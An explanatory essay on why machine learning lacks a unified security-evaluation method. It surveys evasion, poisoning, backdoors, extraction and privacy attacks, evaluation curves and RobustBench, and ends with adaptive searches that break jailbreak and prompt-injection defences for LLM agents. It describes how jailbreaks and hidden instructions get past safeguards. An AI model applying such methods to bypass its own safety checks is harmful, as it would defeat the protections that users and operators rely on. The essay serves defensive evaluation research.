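# Why machine learning has no unified method for testing security across attacks and defences

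## What a security evaluation tests, and what is missing

A security evaluation of a machine learning model measures how well the model withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail. The evaluator chooses a type of attacker to imitate, runs attacks of that type against the model, with or without a defence in place, and counts how often they succeed. This work is part of a field called adversarial machine learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field from 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a filter and still leave it readable. Attacks and defences have since multiplied in image recognition, malware detection and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots, but no common method for testing them has emerged. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues,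 2021) notes the lack of one in a short passage that combines several different requests.

### A model, its data and its use

*SoK*, a survey of the field by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), explains the basic process using the example of a program that classifies software as malicious or benign. The developers first collect training data, here a large set of programs, each with its correct label. They then choose a model, a mathematical function $f_\theta(x)$ that takes an input $x$ (the program to be classified, turned into a list of numbers) and returns a prediction. Training changes the model's parameters $\theta$, the adjustable numbers inside the function, to move the predictions closer to the labels. A loss function, $\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$, measures how far a prediction is from the correct label $y$. Next the developers measure the model's accuracy, the share of examples it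 labels correctly, on a test set of examples not used in training. They then fix $\theta$ and use the model on new inputs.

A language model follows the same pattern. Its developers train it on a very large body of text and usually train it further to refuse certain requests. It then responds to whatever prompts users type.

High test accuracy is weak evidence of security. Papernot and colleagues point out that it rests on the assumption that the inputs a model meets in use come from the same source as its training data, and that most attacks break this assumption, either during training or afterwards. Accuracy is also an average, so a model can score close to 100% and still be wrong about inputs that rarely occur naturally but that an attacker can search for.

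### The main attacks

An evasion attack makes a trained model give a wrong output by altering its input, without changing the model. In one example from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an attacker alters a stop sign so that a vision system mistakes it for a speed limit sign (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

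Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data to change what the model learns. In one attack on spam filters that Ramirez and colleagues describe, the attacker used a blacklisted address to send messages that read like ordinary mail. The filter marked them as spam and later trained on them. A backdoor is a poisoning attack whose effect stays hidden until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. A sign-recognition network with a backdoor might read ordinary stop signs correctly and misread only those with a particular sticker. Backdoor and evasion attacks can look alike from outside because both involve a doctored input, but an evasion attacker looks for a weakness the model already has, while a backdoor attacker plants one during training and knows in advance what will set it off.

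In model extraction, the attacker wants a copy of the model. For example, a customer of an online image classifier could send it many thousands of pictures and train a rival model on the labels it returns.

Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) explain in their survey *SoK* that these attacks exploit differences between how a model behaves on its training records and how it behaves on other records. If the training data came from a dating app, or from patients with a particular illness, confirming that someone's record was there reveals something private about them.

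A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce what its safety rules forbid. A chatbot might refuse a plain request for dangerous instructions but supply them when the user presents the request as a scene in a novel.

### Two formulas and two measures

Evasion has the tidiest mathematics of these attacks, and much of the work on evaluation grew up around it. In the notation of Duddu and colleagues, the attacker solves

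$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y).$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input, $\|\delta\|$ is its size, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. The attacker looks for the permitted change that maximises the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is. For images, researchers often measure the size of $\delta$ as the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and $\epsilon = 8$, the attacker may change every value by up to 8, which a person would barely notice.

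The best-known defence, adversarial training, puts a minimum around that maximum:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y),$$

where $D$ is the training data and $|D|$ the number of examples in it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this min-max form to bring attack and defence into one problem. The inner maximum is the attack. The outer minimum is the training: the developers look for a damaging change to each example, then adjust $\theta$ to lower the loss on the damaged version, and keep going.

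For a large network, nobody can normally compute the inner maximum exactly. An attack searches for a harmful $\delta$, and a better search might find a worse one. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and tried to find out how much it mattered. For each of several images, they started the search from 100,000 random points within the permitted range. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on the slope of the loss would do much better than theirs, but they conceded that isolated and much worse points could still exist. Ruling those out takes a proof, or certificate, that covers every change within the limit.

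One of two measures that recur in the literature is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The search for successful attacks may miss some, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the model's accuracy under the worst permitted attack on the same inputs. The result depends on the attacker as well as the model, so it can be interpreted only if one knows who was attacking and within what limits. In 2017, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, the best network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against an attacker with full access to it and 64% against weaker attackers without that access. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and a far easier task, the two figures were above 89% and above 95%. Later models have passed 70% on CIFAR-10 under full access.

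Attack success rate is the share of attempts or goals on which an attack succeeds, under a stated counting rule. The rule affects the result even in simple cases. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly before an attack and only 450 after it, giving a robust accuracy of 45%. The attack success rate is 50% (450 of 900) if the experimenter counts only the images the model originally labelled correctly. It is 55% (550 of 1,000) if every wrong answer counts, including the 100 that were wrong before the attack. A jailbreak has no correct label to check against, so a person, a rule or another model has to judge whether the answer was really a forbidden one.

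### The missing method

Near the end of their survey (a preprint dated 2021 that appeared in February 2022), Ramirez and colleagues suggest further research. They write that nobody had formally attained a unified method for "exhaustive security evaluation" of a model's robustness. They believe such a method would let researchers better assess, in every experiment, how attack and defence strategies affect each other. They suggest extending it to privacy, with special attention to the training set and the hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training begins. They add that Biggio and Roli had proposed a method that could partly meet this need.

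Ramirez and colleagues give no further argument for the gap. They reviewed more than 80 papers, nearly all about poisoning, but do not use them to show that the gap exists, and they set no test for whether someone has closed it. For the point about attack and defence, they cite *Machine Learning Security* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a survey that by its own summary offers "several suggestions on security evaluations", which fall short of a method. Earlier in their own survey, they credit Biggio and Roli's approach, which plots a model's performance against attacks of increasing strength, with a comprehensive evaluation of the model's overall security. They do not explain which part of the need that approach leaves unmet.

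The later, more cautious verdict is the better one. Biggio and Roli restrict their framework to supervised learning, where every training example has a label, and work out evasion and poisoning in detail. They mention model extraction and other attacks on confidentiality, but refer the reader elsewhere for them.

So the 2022 claim is probably correct, but it is only an assertion. Checking it requires separating the three requirements it combines, because a method could easily meet one and fail the others. The method should be *unified*, using one procedure for all classes of attack; *exhaustive*, leaving out nothing relevant; and *interaction-aware*, measuring attacks and defences jointly.

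Unification is difficult because success means something different for each class of attack. Experimenters report robust accuracy for evasion, the fall in ordinary accuracy for poisoning, and the attack success rate for jailbreaks. For model extraction, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, distinguish the accuracy of the stolen copy, which is how often it gives the correct label, from its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same label as the original. If the original and the copy are each right 90% of the time but make their mistakes on different inputs, the copy's fidelity is only 80%. The formulas for evasion do not apply to poisoning either, because an evasion attacker works against a finished model, while a poisoner chooses data first and sees the effect only after training. In principle, the evaluator therefore needs another training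 run to test each candidate poisoning attack.

Even within a single class of attack, researchers share few common practices. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that only a small fraction stated a threat model, an explicit account of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. They had to reconstruct most of the others from the experiments. Few of the attacks were comparable with one another. A shared procedure for describing the attacker, running the attack and reporting the result would be a useful form of unified method, even if it didn't reduce everything to one number. This is closer to what Oliynyk and colleagues recommend for their own area.

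An exhaustive evaluation would need a complete list of what could go wrong, and the published lists disagree. Xue and colleagues sort the threats into five categories. Duddu and colleagues have eight, including discriminatory behaviour towards particular groups of people, which needs no attacker. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) try to unify the subject by sorting attacks by direction, such as from data to model or from model to data. They include the removal of watermarks from images and text, but choose not to emphasise classical evasion because, they say, others have surveyed it thoroughly. Vassilev and colleagues state that NIST's taxonomy and terms are a starting point and are not meant to be exhaustive.

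Even with a complete list, researchers would still have to do the testing. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), another, much more analytical survey of poisoning, matches published defences to the attacks their inventors tested them against. Around fifty defences had been tested against backdoors whose trigger is a small patch on the image, and eleven against triggers that are a meaningful feature of the scene. Some of the more elaborate poisoning attacks had been tested against one defence or none. An empty cell in the survey's table means that nobody had tested that pairing. It is no evidence that the defence would fail, but for an exhaustive evaluation a missing test is as bad as a failure.

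Testing for interaction means, at a minimum, running every attack against both the defended and the undefended model, which is roughly what Ramirez and colleagues ask for. But a defence against one attack can change a model's exposure to others. Adversarial training protects against evasion and, as Duddu and colleagues report, can make membership inference easier. Attacks can also affect other attacks. Wang and Luan cite work in which poisoning raised a model's exposure to membership inference, and other work in which a backdoor made the model harder to extract. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* concluded that there was "little knowledge" of how poisoning interacts with other attacks.

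The demands also conflict. With six kinds of attack and ten defences, an evaluator who tests one defence at a time has 60 pairs to run. If defences can be combined freely, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sets of defences, including the empty one, and $6 \times 1{,}024 = 6{,}144$ cases for a single model, dataset and attack strength. Each attack added to make the evaluation more exhaustive adds another 1,024 cases, and if the new attack is a form of poisoning, each of those may require training a model from scratch.

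## The first general procedure: model the attacker, then raise the attack strength

The approach that Ramirez and colleagues credited to Biggio and Roli is described most fully in an earlier paper from the same group at the University of Cagliari. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017), which first appeared in a journal in 2014, sets out a procedure that a designer could apply to any classifier before using it.

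Ordinary testing can't account for an attacker who changes the distribution of the data, and testers can't collect attacks that haven't happened yet. Biggio and colleagues therefore proposed a what-if analysis, in which the tester assumes a particular attacker, works out what that attacker would do to the data, builds datasets to match, and tests on those.

### From an attacker to a dataset

The designer begins with the attacker's goal. In an integrity violation, something malicious gets through, such as a spam email that reaches the inbox. In an availability violation, the system makes too many mistakes for legitimate users to rely on it. In a privacy violation, the attacker learns something confidential. An attack can also target a few samples or be indiscriminate. The designer then expresses the goal as a quantity to maximise, such as the share of spam that the filter accepts.

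The attacker's knowledge has five parts: the training data, the features (the measurements that represent each input), the learning algorithm, the parameters it learned, and any feedback the attacker can get by sending queries. The attacker's capability covers whether they can alter training data, test data or both, how many samples of each class they can alter, and which features they can change and by how much. It also includes constraints from the application, such as a malware author being unable to delete the code that does the damage.

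Once the designer has specified all this, they find the attack strategy by solving an optimisation problem for the permitted changes that best serve the attacker's goal, given what the attacker knows.

The designer then translates the strategy into statistics. Let $Y$ be the class of a sample, legitimate ($L$) or malicious ($M$), let $X$ be its features, and let $A$ record whether the attacker has manipulated it ($T$) or not ($F$). Biggio and colleagues write

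$$p(X, Y, A) = p(Y)\; p(A \mid Y)\; p(X \mid Y, A),$$

once for the training data and once for the test data. The first factor is the mix of classes, the second is the share of each class that the attacker has manipulated, and the third describes what the samples look like. Samples the attacker has left alone keep their original distribution.

Evasion and poisoning differ only in which distribution the attack changes. Evasion changes the test distribution and leaves the training distribution as it was, while poisoning does the reverse. In evasion of a spam filter, for example, the test data has $p(A=T \mid Y=M) = 1$ and $p(A=T \mid Y=L) = 0$, meaning that the attacker modifies every spam email and no legitimate one.

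To generate a dataset, the evaluator draws a class from $p(Y)$, a value of $A$ for that class, and then a sample, repeating this until the set is large enough. The evaluator rarely has a formula for the manipulated samples, so they usually simulate a pool of them and draw from it. In some poisoning attacks, each new sample depends on those already planted, so the evaluator has to add them one at a time. The rest of the test is conventional. The evaluator trains the model on the generated training set, measures its performance on the generated test set, and averages the results over several splits of the original data.

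### The security evaluation curve

Each such test measures performance against an attacker of one strength, meaning how much the attacker may change, such as the number of words in an email or the fraction of the training set. (Later work often uses the term "attack budget", which also covers queries and computing time.) Biggio and colleagues repeated the test at increasing strengths and plotted performance against strength. The resulting security evaluation curve starts with the ordinary test result, at strength zero, and shows how quickly performance falls as strength increases.

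Suppose filter A catches 98% of unaltered spam and loses three percentage points for every word a spammer can change. Filter B catches only 94% but loses one point per word. If the spammer can change $k$ words, A catches $98 - 3k$ per cent and B catches $94 - k$ per cent. Both catch 92% at $k = 2$. At five words, A catches 83% and B catches 89%, and at ten words, A catches 68% and B catches 84%.

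A would score higher on an ordinary test, but the curve favours B if spammers can change more than two words. The curve doesn't show how many words they will change, so the designer has to estimate that from knowledge of spammers. In practice the lines are seldom straight, and a filter that performs well at low attack strength can fail badly at a slightly higher one, which is a reason to test many strengths.

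### Three applications

Biggio and colleagues tested spam filters on the first 20,000 messages of TREC 2007, a public collection of real email, training on the earlier half and testing on the later half. They compared eight filters, combining each of two kinds of linear classifier with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. The classifiers were logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary between two classes as far as it can from the nearest training examples. The simulated spammer knew every weight in the filter and could insert innocent words or disguise suspicious ones, up to a limit per message.

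With no attack, the eight filters performed almost identically. Under attack, detection fell to zero for all of them, but some filters reached zero after 30 changed words and others took up to 50. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every attack strength. A plausible reason is that a filter that spreads its weight over many words forces the spammer to change more of them. Biggio and Roli date several defences based on this intuition to before 2010. The designer could use the curves to choose between filters that had almost the same accuracy without an attack.

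The biometric example tested the common belief that a system checking both face and fingerprint would be hard to fool because an impostor would have to fake both. Biggio and colleagues took matching scores for 517 people from a NIST collection and set the decision threshold so that the system accepted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. They then let impostors copy one trait perfectly. The system accepted 10% of impostors who copied the face and about 70% of those who copied the fingerprint.

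To get these figures, the researchers replaced the impostor's score for one trait with the genuine user's score rather than making a fake finger. This assumes a perfect copy, which they conceded may be too pessimistic. They also tested only one attack strength, so the experiment doesn't show how good a copy would have to be to make the system unsafe.

In the third application, the curves actually crossed. The model was an intrusion detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything unusual. It represented each packet by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurred in it. Biggio and colleagues trained it on 20,000 packets that a web server received on one day and tested it on 20,000 from the next day, plus 205 malicious samples. The attacker poisoned the training data with packets whose byte frequencies matched those of the later intrusions,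 so that the detector would learn to treat the intrusions as normal.

The designer had to choose a setting, $\gamma$, that controls how closely the model fits individual training packets. Without poisoning, $\gamma = 0.5$ performed slightly better than $\gamma = 0.01$, but it was already worse when about 1% of the training set, roughly 200 packets, was poisoned. At $\gamma = 0.01$, performance barely changed until the poisoned share passed 30%. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the model forms a small peak of "normality" around every training packet, including the planted ones, while the lower setting smooths these peaks out. Biggio and colleagues recommended $\gamma = 0.01$ unless the designer thinks an attacker could not realistically poison more than 1% of the training set. The simulation favours the attacker, however, because the planted packets had exactly the same features as the intrusions in the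 test set.

### Evasion, poisoning and privacy in one study

The Cagliari group and collaborators soon applied the procedure to three kinds of attack on support vector machines. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) added an explicit instruction to repeat the evaluation for attackers with different levels of knowledge and capability.

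Their evasion experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, each represented by counts of about 100 keywords that describe the file's structure. Removing a keyword can break a PDF, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords. Linear SVMs missed almost all the malicious files after five to ten additions. SVMs with an RBF kernel, which can draw a curved boundary around groups of training examples, took more additions to evade.

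They also tested an attacker who didn't know the trained model and had to build a substitute from 100 files labelled by the target. This attacker did only slightly worse than one with full knowledge, so keeping the parameters secret would have given little protection.

A further variation made the manipulated files resemble harmless ones more closely. This made the fully informed attack less effective against the linear SVM but markedly more effective against one of the RBF models. That RBF model therefore had two quite different curves for the same data, attacker's knowledge and limit on changes, and an evaluator who had drawn only the first curve would have overestimated the model's security.

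To test poisoning, the researchers trained linear SVMs to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, using 100 training images. In the examples shown, each the best of five attempts, a single planted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. When the researchers averaged over many runs without picking the best starting point, the attacker needed 4–6% of the training data to do the same damage. The attacker also knew the whole training set and chose the labels of the planted images. Choosing labels isn't possible where trusted people do the labelling.

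Privacy went differently. The assumed attacker knew every training record except one and wanted to recover the missing one. The researchers offered a defence with a mathematical guarantee, differential privacy, which adds random noise to the trained model. A randomised training procedure $R$ satisfies it at level $\beta$ if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any possible model $g$,

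$$\Pr(R(D) = g) \le e^{\beta} \Pr(R(D') = g).$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, swapping one person's record can raise the probability of any particular model by at most about 10.5%, so the model reveals little about that person. A smaller $\beta$ gives more privacy but needs more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues proved bounds on both effects, but nobody had yet developed a practical privacy attack on SVMs. They didn't test one, so there was no curve. An evaluator could use the framework to describe the attacker precisely and still have no attack to run. $\beta$ can't replace attack strength as the curve's axis, because it is a setting of the defence.

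### What "Wild Patterns" added

Biggio and Roli extended the framework to deep networks and clarified its terms. They sorted attacks by what the attacker knows into white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything, grey-box attacks, where the attacker typically knows the features and the type of model but not the training data or parameters, and black-box attacks. They warned that even a black-box attacker knows something, since anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess what kinds of pictures it was trained on. They also distinguished attacks meant to cause any wrong answer from attacks meant to cause a specific one.

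Evasion and poisoning became cases of one formula:

$$D_a^{\star} \in \arg\max_{D_a' \in \Phi(D_a)} \mathcal{A}(D_a', K).$$

$D_a$ is the attacker's initial set of samples, $\Phi(D_a)$ is the set of permitted modifications, $K$ is the attacker's knowledge, and $\mathcal{A}$ measures how well the attack serves the goal. Increasing the strength means enlarging $\Phi$. In evasion, $\mathcal{A}$ is the model's confidence in a wrong answer. In poisoning that aims to cause as many errors as possible, it is the loss on clean data after training on the poisoned set:

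$$\max_{D_a' \in \Phi(D_a)} \ell(D_{\text{val}}, \theta^{\star}) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{\star} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_a', \theta).$$

Here $D_{\text{tr}}$ is the clean training data, $D_{\text{val}}$ is separate clean data for measuring the damage, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the quantity that training minimises. The attacker moves first and the developers then train the model, which reverses the order in adversarial training.

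Biggio and Roli also objected that many papers on image networks looked for the smallest change that would flip a label. That measures how sensitive a model is, but a real attacker who can change an image up to some limit has no reason to stop at the first wrong answer. The attacker does better by making the model as confidently wrong as possible. Several defences that had worked against the smallest changes failed against these high-confidence attacks.

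One example was the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which had to recognise 28 kinds of object. A defended version rejected any image whose features lay far from those of the training images. It did better than the undefended version only when the changes to an image were small, and it made some extra mistakes when there was no attack. With larger changes, the network's internal features for a doctored picture of laundry detergent became indistinguishable from those of a cup, although the picture still looked nothing like a cup.

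Their history of PDF malware detection shows how badly a curve can mislead. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy had succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files against an SVM with an RBF kernel. They suspected that the model's nonlinearity protected it. But the attack suited linear classifiers. The Cagliari group and others, including the same two researchers, then developed one for nonlinear classifiers, which worked, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too. Any curve drawn with the first attack would have been nearly flat. (Testing a defence with an attack designed against it, an adaptive attack, has since become a subject of its own.)

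This undercuts Biggio and Roli's claim in the same paper that a complete curve assures the evaluator that performance should not drop by more than some amount if the attacker's changes stay within a given limit. The assurance holds only if the attack finds the worst permitted change at every strength. Like measured robust accuracy, a measured curve is an upper limit on worst-case performance, and a better attack can push it lower.

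### How far it meets the three demands

The framework comes closest to a unified method. It gave researchers a common way to describe attackers, and researchers well outside Cagliari adopted it. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Canada's National Research Council, uses the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability as the core of threat modelling for machine learning engineers.

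The results are much less unified than the descriptions. Each class of attack has its own measure of success, and the unit of attack strength on the horizontal axis also varies. It may be words, keywords or poisoned records. No rule converts ten changed words into an equivalent percentage of poisoned packets, so a designer can compare two spam filters under one attack but can't say whether a filter is more secure against evasion than against poisoning.

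The evaluator also has to supply the attack. Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that a procedure meant for every application can give only general guidance on simulating attacks, and that its results depend on the data. So two careful evaluators could follow every step, write different attacks and get different curves for the same model, as happened within a single study of PDF files.

The framework is not exhaustive, and it has no rule for when to stop testing. The last step of the 2014 procedure for SVMs is to vary the attacker or think of another scenario. Each curve covers one attack on one system, and the spam example alone needed eight curves for the same attack with the same attacker knowledge.

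In the original paper, Biggio and colleagues noted that the single variable $A$ could become several, $A_1, \dots, A_m$, one for each kind of manipulation, with a joint distribution to capture any dependence between them. An evaluator could use this to simulate an attacker who fakes a face and a fingerprint together, but none of the paper's three applications did so. A designer can also draw one curve with a defence and one without, as in the iCub experiment, to measure the defence's effect on the chosen attack. But the procedure has no step for checking whether the defence makes some other attack easier.

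### A common language that model extraction has barely used

Researchers use a shared vocabulary much more for some classes of attack than for others. Evasion has established threat models, guidelines for testing defences, and public benchmarks. In 2025, Oliynyk and colleagues found nothing comparable for model extraction and built a threat model for it from the scheme in "Wild Patterns".

Oliynyk and colleagues described the attacker's knowledge by the data available for queries (four types), the detail in the target's outputs (three levels), and whether the copy has the same architecture as the target. This gives $4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$ scenarios. They sorted the 47 papers on image classifiers into these scenarios and found that a quarter had no papers, more than half had at most three, and none had more than 11. They argue that only attacks within the same scenario can be fairly compared,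 since an attacker with the target's own training data has a much easier task than one with no real images.

Even choosing the scenario required judgement, because papers disagreed on what "data-free" meant. Some papers called an attack data-free only if it used no real images at any stage. Others used the term if the copy was trained without real images, even when the image generator that supplied the queries had been trained on them.

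The natural security evaluation curve for extraction would plot the copy's fidelity against the number of queries, but the published results rarely make this possible. Some papers report how many queries their attack needed and others the maximum they allowed, and the two can differ widely. No single measure of success appears in all 47 papers. Twelve report transferability, the share of evasion inputs designed to fool the copy that also fool the original, but their limits on the size of the change to each input range from 0.01 to 0.9. Larger changes generally fool more models, so a high score may be due more to a loose limit than to a close copy.

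Most of the experiments also use easy tasks. All but two of the papers used CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion MNIST, which has small clothing images in the same format as MNIST. Only seven papers stated whether the target model had been trained from scratch or from an existing model, although an attacker who starts from the same public model as the target can have a considerable advantage.

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that future papers state the attacker's data, the target's outputs and architecture, any pre-trained models and the query budget. They also recommend that papers report accuracy and fidelity together with the number of queries. Biggio and colleagues asked designers to write down largely the same items in 2014.

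## Why a defence must be tested by attacks designed against it

Even with a complete threat model, the evaluator must still choose which attacks to run. The threat model limits what the attacker may do, but it usually leaves far too many possibilities to try them all. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). If the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8, there are 17 options per value and up to $17^{3072}$ altered versions of one image.

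A claim of robustness covers all of them. Let $s(a, d)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $d$, let $S$ be the set of attacks that the threat model permits, and let $T$ be the attacks the evaluator actually runs. Then

$$\max_{a \in T} s(a,d) \;\le\; \max_{a \in S} s(a,d).$$

The evaluator measures the left side, but the claim is about the right side. The two are equal only if $T$ includes an attack as strong as any in $S$. If it doesn't, adding more weak attacks to $T$ won't make them equal.

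The strongest attack depends on the defence. Suppose attack A succeeds 90% of the time against an undefended chatbot and attack B succeeds 40% of the time. The developers add a filter that recognises the wording typical of A, and A's success rate drops to 2% while B's stays at 40%. An attacker who knows about the filter then rewords A and succeeds 85% of the time. An evaluator who reran only the original A would report a 2% success rate. An older test set is unlikely to contain the reworded version, because nobody had a reason to write it before the filter existed.

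The reworded version of A is an adaptive attack. The PDF malware detectors of 2013 looked safe for want of one.

### From obfuscated gradients to RobustBench

A search program is a better test than a fixed list of inputs because it computes new inputs for each model. Most attacks on image classifiers are programs of this kind. They follow the gradient, the slope of the loss, which shows how to change each pixel to make the model's answer worse. But developers can make the gradient useless, for instance by adding a processing step that has no well-defined slope. The program then can't find the damaging changes, even though they still exist.

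In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this problem "obfuscated gradients". *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts eight defences broken in the 2018 paper and describes hidden or misleading gradients as the most common reason for false claims of robustness.

The guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* followed in 2019. Their checklist, as summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), includes running adaptive attacks, using several different kinds of attack, and checking that each search has converged, meaning that running it longer would not improve it. This advice proved hard to follow. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, although the developers of several had tried their own adaptive attacks. By 2025, according to Carlini and colleagues, later analysis had shown that more than thirty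 peer-reviewed defences against evasion were ineffective.

In 2020, Croce and Hein offered a more automatic solution called AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings so the result doesn't depend on the user's skill. Two follow the gradient using different measures of how wrong the model is. A third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), many models that had seemed reliable did significantly worse under this test.

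*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, maintains a public ranking of robust image classifiers using AutoAttack. Its instructions for new users include a demonstration in which a model classifies 50 CIFAR-10 pictures. The model gets 46 right when there is no attack, 29 under a standard gradient attack, and 26 under two of AutoAttack's four components.

RobustBench could standardise its test only by restricting the defences it accepts. A model's gradients must generally not be zero, its output must involve no randomness, and it must not run an optimisation for each input. Croce and colleagues explain that defences breaking these rules often just make gradient attacks harder, without adding much real robustness. They argue that adaptive attacks are mostly unnecessary for accurately estimating the robustness of the remaining models. They still welcome adaptive results from outsiders,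 especially where AutoAttack warns that its figure may be too high, because they aim to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

RobustBench is still the standard reference for this kind of evasion, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) calls it the reference benchmark. But its ranking has hardly changed. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models on the main CIFAR-10 list in July 2026, all published between 2018 and 2024. The leading model, from 2024, classifies 93.68% of ordinary test images correctly and 73.71% under attack. It was still first in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026). Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have stopped submitting models because their interest had shifted to language models.

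### Twelve language-model defences, tested again

Defences for language models mostly address jailbreaks and prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else. This is especially dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning that it can use tools to send messages, change files or make bookings.

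Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve such defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025; presented at USENIX Security 2026). They considered the testing of language-model defences worse than that of image classifiers a decade earlier. Most developers had reused fixed lists of old attack prompts or run general-purpose attack programs without adjusting them to the defence.

Three of the twelve defences work by changing the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds protective wording found by automated search. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that try to detect and block dangerous text.

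Data Sentinel and MELON rely on information the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats failure to repeat the word as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the untrusted text.

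Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of search, each of which repeatedly proposed attacks, scored them, and kept and revised the best. The first followed gradients inside the model. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to propose better attacks, rewarding its successes. The third was an evolutionary search in which a language model revised earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target. The fourth was a competition among human attackers. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how much computation it would take to break.

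Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The MetaSecAlign paper, for example, had reported 2% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent handles jobs such as email, workplace chat and travel. The evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time. The Data Sentinel paper had reported that its defence missed almost no attacks, but reinforcement learning evaded it in every case. Reinforcement learning also succeeded in 100% of cases against Circuit Breakers and 98% against RPO, both tested on a standard collection of harmful requests. It succeeded every time against StruQ too, although there the attacker only had to make the model produce a particular phrase.

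For the defences that can be added to any agent, Nasr and colleagues compared AgentDojo's fixed attack with their evolutionary search on the same models. These are the attack success rates for two of the models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
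| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

(The search figures for Protect AI leave out some tasks that the filter made impossible for the attacker.)

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so testing any of these defences on that model with that attack would have given a success rate of 0% and shown nothing about the defence. With the search, the success rate was 75% without a defence, and differences between the defences became measurable. Spotlighting lowered the rate to 47%, a defence gain of 28 percentage points (the rate without the defence minus the rate with it), while PromptGuard's gain was zero.

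Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. That fits the Gemini figures but not Spotlighting's result on GPT-5 Mini. They expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible, but they didn't show it. They also ran the search only once per case and say that results vary a lot between runs, so some of the 28 points could be chance. PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

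More than 500 people took part in the human competition, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On the 29 cases that both people and the evolutionary search had attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and people collectively succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the humans, since many people worked on each case and the search had a single run. Of the three people who tried all 29, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

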